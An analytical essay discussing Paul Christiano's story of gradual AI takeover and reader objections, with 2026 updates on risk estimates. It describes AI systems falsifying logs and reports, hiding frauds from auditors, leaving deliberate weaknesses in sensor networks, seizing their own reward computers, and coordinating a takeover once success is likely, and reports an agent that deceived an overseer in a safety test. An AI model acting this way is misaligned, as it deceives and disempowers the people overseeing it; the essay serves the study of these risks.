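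The system may never receive the penalty during training. If the penalty for discovery is 990, a fraud with a 1.5% chance of discovery should lose reward on average. But if the system tries it 100 times, there is a 22% chance that nobody discovers any of the attempts, and training then only rewards the fraud. A system that has seen penalties for similar frauds may avoid it anyway, as the systems in Christiano's story would.

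This argument assumes that a system behaves as if it were weighing the odds. It fails at this step if training instead produces a system that doesn't commit fraud at all.

### Honesty or better concealment

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) described a "fork in the road". After enough penalties, a system may learn not to misbehave, or it may learn to avoid only the misbehaviour that people would probably detect. Either lesson would prevent every failure that people know how to penalise, and Christiano did not know which one training would produce.

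He described several ways a system might cheat. It might flatter the person who rates it, write code that breaks the rater's simple tests, create false logs to hide an error, or replace the software that people use to investigate a computer remotely. At the extreme, it might disempower everyone who could later correct its score. Most of these cheats fail once people investigate more thoroughly, so a system that understood this would have no reason to try them one after another. It might instead behave well until it could disempower those people. People might therefore see some small frauds early on, then a long period of good behaviour, which could mean that the problem was over or that they could no longer see it.

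Christiano was particularly worried about training on serious incidents. If AI systems did something terrible and developers trained on it as an example of what not to do, other systems might learn only that an attempt has "got to be bigger" to succeed. A developer who discovers a small fraud has a milder version of the same problem, because correcting it also removes a warning.

A member of Christiano's audience suggested training systems to remain uncertain about what people want and to treat each reward as evidence about it. Such a system would have less reason to falsify its score, because it would learn nothing about what people want from a false one. Christiano replied that this depends on the system's initial beliefs and on how it interprets the evidence. He thought many approaches were plausible but none was very good yet.

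Current models don't settle the question, because both branches of the fork predict good behaviour on work that people can check. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from an internal Anthropic document, evhub (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. These views are consistent for the same reason. Experiments on patched rewards had mixed results, which suggests that the outcome depends on how developers train a model.

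### How hard the world will be to understand

Some readers doubted that AI systems could hide much in an ordinary product. One said that a car is still a box with wheels and an engine, and that a design system is unlikely to hide a machine gun in the steering wheel by accident. Another added that a gun would increase the car's weight and cost without improving its score. A more likely fault would be a missing structural part that no crash test required but that would have saved lives in real crashes. The manufacturer could add this to the score and be prototyping a new design within a week.

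This objection is good where the harm is easy to see. Investigators can count deaths on the road without understanding how an AI system designed the car, and faster design makes patches faster too. The objection is weaker for a factory that makes parts for other factories, since no customer uses the product and a fault may take a long time to reach anyone who would complain.

People also rely today on systems they don't understand. Christiano said in 2023 that he didn't understand an Amazon warehouse and relied on other people to run it sensibly. He did not think this was bad in itself, or that it would necessarily be bad if only AI systems understood the warehouse. But for now, somebody usually does understand it and can object.

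One reader compared the story to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when even specialists admitted they did not fully understand some financial products but carried on while the money came in. The comparison shows that people will rely on results they can't explain. But the losses in 2008 eventually appeared, whereas Christiano's ending requires AI systems to keep the losses out of every record indefinitely.

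The speed of change matters more than the complexity of any single machine. Christiano guessed that the transition from a slightly strange world to extremely fast technological change would take 3 to 30 years. He set the story near the fast end of that range, and thought a much slower transition would be significantly less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems.

Another reader asked whether people could keep up by enhancing their own intelligence. Christiano replied that this would delay the failure, but perhaps not by many years. If growth were on course to become explosive in 2045 and oversight to fail in 2040, the failure could not be postponed for long. The extra time would help only if people used it to build competitive, trustworthy AI systems or to agree not to deploy untrustworthy ones.

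### An inspector that exposes the rest

AI systems that audit factories and build sensors also compete with one another. One reader asked why a security AI couldn't earn a large reward by exposing the others' plan to take over the cameras.

Christiano replied that this would work if people could follow the demonstration. In that case they would hardly need to rely on conflict between AI systems, because they would train some systems to explain risks to them. The story therefore has to assume the plan doesn't look clearly bad even after somebody has pointed out every catch. The plan might involve tiny machines that behave in complicated ways, or computer systems whose interactions nobody can work out, and a simulation or experiment might cost too much. Christiano called this one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than he expected.

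A demonstration that people can follow is a form of hard evidence, which Kofman and Lawarrée's two-auditor scheme also needs. An inspector could provide it without explaining the whole factory, by showing people an empty warehouse or a camera that transmits a normal picture while its lens is covered. Many frauds probably leave evidence this simple, even in a factory that nobody understands. But heavy penalties remove the easily discovered frauds first, so those that remain are the least likely to leave such evidence.

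The inspector also needs a reason to report problems. Christiano explained in his 2023 talk that while people are in control, a system that misbehaves alone will lose, because other systems will oppose or report it. But systems trained in similar ways may all have the same flaw, and a takeover may become worthwhile for all of them at once. He compared this to a coup, which people join only if they expect others to join.

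The earlier figures show why there might be little warning. If a system gains 10 from a successful takeover and loses 990 in a failed one, it does best to join only when the chance of success is above 99%. If it gains 990 from success instead, it does best to join once the chance is above 50%. A heavier penalty for failure makes an attempt less likely, but also makes any attempt that does happen likely to succeed.

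Christiano suggested that a war could start such a takeover by weakening human control. Some systems might also begin to behave strangely, and others might join in, taking this as a sign that people were losing control. The easier a joint takeover would be, the fewer systems it would take to start one.

### AI debate and help with research

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, asked why safety researchers in the story didn't use AI to solve the problem. He suggested they could have AI systems debate each other in front of a judge, or ask several AI advisers to propose better training methods and criticise one another's proposals. Christiano replied that the researchers probably do this, and that developers trained the story's AI systems with methods like these or better ones, but he wasn't sure any of these methods would change the outcome.

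Dai suggested that the story should explain what went wrong when researchers tried them, but Christiano did not describe a specific failure. In his notes to the story, he wrote only that there is a reasonable chance the problem isn't very tractable, even with powerful AI assistance and a huge amount of work. The largest gap in the argument is that the story assumes AI-assisted oversight falls behind without showing why it must. Christiano expected people to have more time to work on the problem than they do in the story, and to make much more progress.

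Specialists still disagree about how hard it is to align superhuman AI. In an August 2026 debate recorded in *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said he expected the task to be beyond the reach of current human institutions. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution, signalled strong disagreement. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate gave little or no improvement over a single AI judge in early tests on sabotaged AI safety research.

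### Recognising manipulation

Dai also worried that AI-powered propaganda would leave people unable to think clearly. Christiano expected automated systems to read most messages before a person did. He thought senders might have to pay a deposit or accept legal liability for any harm their messages caused. He also argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much ability as producing one. An attacker chooses a message by predicting that it will probably mislead the reader, and an equally capable defender can make the same prediction.

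Audits could catch selective reporting by comparing reports over time. Suppose a factory's AI system writes five equally plausible reports every quarter and always sends the most flattering. One such report isn't suspicious, since a factory that chose at random would send it a fifth of the time. But the chance of randomly choosing the most flattering report six times in a row is only 1 in 15,625, so an auditor that could reconstruct the five possibilities each quarter would notice the pattern.

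Dai objected that an attack could look like an ordinary conversation about philosophy and lead to a false conclusion that neither the person nor their AI could recognise as false. Christiano accepted that the defender has a disadvantage, because it can't see the messages the attacker considered and rejected, and so may be unable to tell steady pressure towards a conclusion from good reasons for it. He thought this could happen only when the right answer depends on something other people know and the defender doesn't, or when the defender has to defer to their judgement.

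An audit often meets that condition, because the factory knows what it produced and the auditor doesn't. Six flattering reports in a row could mean fraud or six good quarters. Equal ability helps an auditor see through a bad argument, but the auditor still needs information about what is in the warehouse. The defence also needs an auditor who is really working for the owner. Christiano compared the whole problem to computer security, and thought it might be too hard for civilisation to cope with even though it wasn't especially hard in principle.

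### A fault in each machine or in the system

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who had recently published a similar story, asked whether the individual machines were at fault or the system they formed. Christiano answered that every machine in the story is at fault. Each one looks for plans that people will judge good in hindsight, and together they achieve that. None of them is trying to help people but failing because of the others.

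He supported this with examples of particular decisions. The factory can predict that its owner will be unhappy to discover the false report months later. The watchdogs alarm or reassure people on request, whereas an honest watchdog would explain the likely dangers as well as it could. The machines that build the sensor network deliberately leave weaknesses in it, which an attacker can use as long as the attacker keeps everything looking normal.

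If the fault lies in each machine, better training could prevent the disaster by changing what the machines pursue. But a fault in the machines doesn't explain why people keep deploying machines they can't trust. They do so because the machines are useful and because any country that stopped alone would be at a disadvantage. One reader, who summarised both stories for a newsletter, argued that each depends on failures of both alignment and coordination, and would stop being plausible if people fixed either one.

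That seems right, and Christiano's other answers support it. Another reader asked whether AI negotiators could help countries agree to halt development until people understood the technology better. Christiano thought this was feasible and might be the easiest way to avoid the failure, although he was focusing on a different solution. He also agreed with Critch that AI could threaten humanity in ways that aligned machines would not prevent.

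### If the systems learn another goal

Christiano doubted that real systems would pursue good-looking results as faithfully as those in his story, because a system can score well in training while pursuing something else. The table compares the story's assumption with two alternatives he described.

| What the system pursues | What it has to control in the end |
|---|---|
| Outcomes that people will judge good in hindsight | The sensors and records everywhere, all at once |
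| High scores for itself or a copy of itself | The computers that record those scores |
| An unrelated goal, for which it behaves well in training to gain power later | Enough resources that people can't take them back |

Both alternatives would usually lead to failure sooner, because a system could take over its own score without corrupting every camera in the world. More and better sensors would also help less. A factory that pursues good-looking results gains nothing from a fraud that the cameras will eventually record, however powerful the factory becomes. If it pursues some unrelated goal, the cameras deter it only while people can still act on what they show. Christiano also thought these alternatives had more possible technical solutions, since training might stop a system from acquiring the wrong goal.

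In his 2023 talk, Christiano described a system that would take control of its own computer for just 30 seconds to give itself a high score. Small, local failures like this could provide excellent evidence of the problem. If developers only trained the systems to stop, they would lose that evidence, and the systems might keep the goal that caused the failures. He expected that researchers could also demonstrate the danger fairly convincingly in a laboratory if it was real.

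The 2021 story is therefore close to a best case for sensors and patches, yet it still ends in catastrophe.

### Warnings and objections in 2026

By November 2026 Christiano had become much more worried about the near future. In the first of his three Toronto lectures, which Wells (2026) quotes in *Driverless*, he put the risk of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He meant a takeover in which AI systems run the world in pursuit of their own goals, and anyone who objects is as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He hoped governments would slow development down.

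In an interview published the following week, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen. These figures are one expert's judgement about a takeover by any route, so they don't show how likely the factory story is.

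Part of the warning is the same as in 2021. Field reports that Christiano and Hinton called training on human ratings a temporary fix and warned that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano gave the example of an AI agent that hid what it had done and tried to deceive a person who opposed it during a safety test.

The expected route to disaster has changed more. The 2021 story takes place over several years in factories, markets and armies. In the 2026 interview, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano's main short-term worry was that AI systems are increasingly automating AI development and could then improve faster than developers can assess the risks. A system might become too advanced for its overseers to judge while it is still in a data centre, before it runs any factories. Mowshowitz thinks the picture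 is otherwise remarkably close to the one Christiano might have given in 2016.

According to Patel, the hope is that AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence during this period of rapid improvement. Dai asked about this kind of help with research in 2021, and people would have less time to check it. Christiano also wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which Constantin reports could take 6 to 12 months. Without that protection, a developer that slowed down for safety could lose its methods to a rival that didn't. Christiano admitted that few people share his view.

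Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI will transform society but expect a slower transition, because they think it will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by AI's abilities. An earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which also had enormous effects. Kapoor and colleagues want many kinds of defence, of which alignment is only one. They consider resilience the most neglected and think it should become central.

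If they are right, the world won't become incomprehensible as quickly as Christiano's story requires. Factory owners would adopt AI only as fast as they could rewrite contracts, satisfy insurers and retrain staff, so they would have time to learn which reports to trust. A more resilient society would also lose less to a fraud that nobody discovered in time.

In his 2021 notes, Christiano agrees that a slow transition would be much safer, so the main disagreement is about speed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil estimated a chance of around 20% that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo estimated more than 50%. They agreed that a serious plan is needed even at the lower figure.

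Institutions are most likely to slow changes that have to pass through them, such as building a factory or replacing an army's weapons. They have less effect on a company that uses its own AI systems to develop better ones in its own data centre. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger against the 2021 story than against Christiano's 2026 warning.
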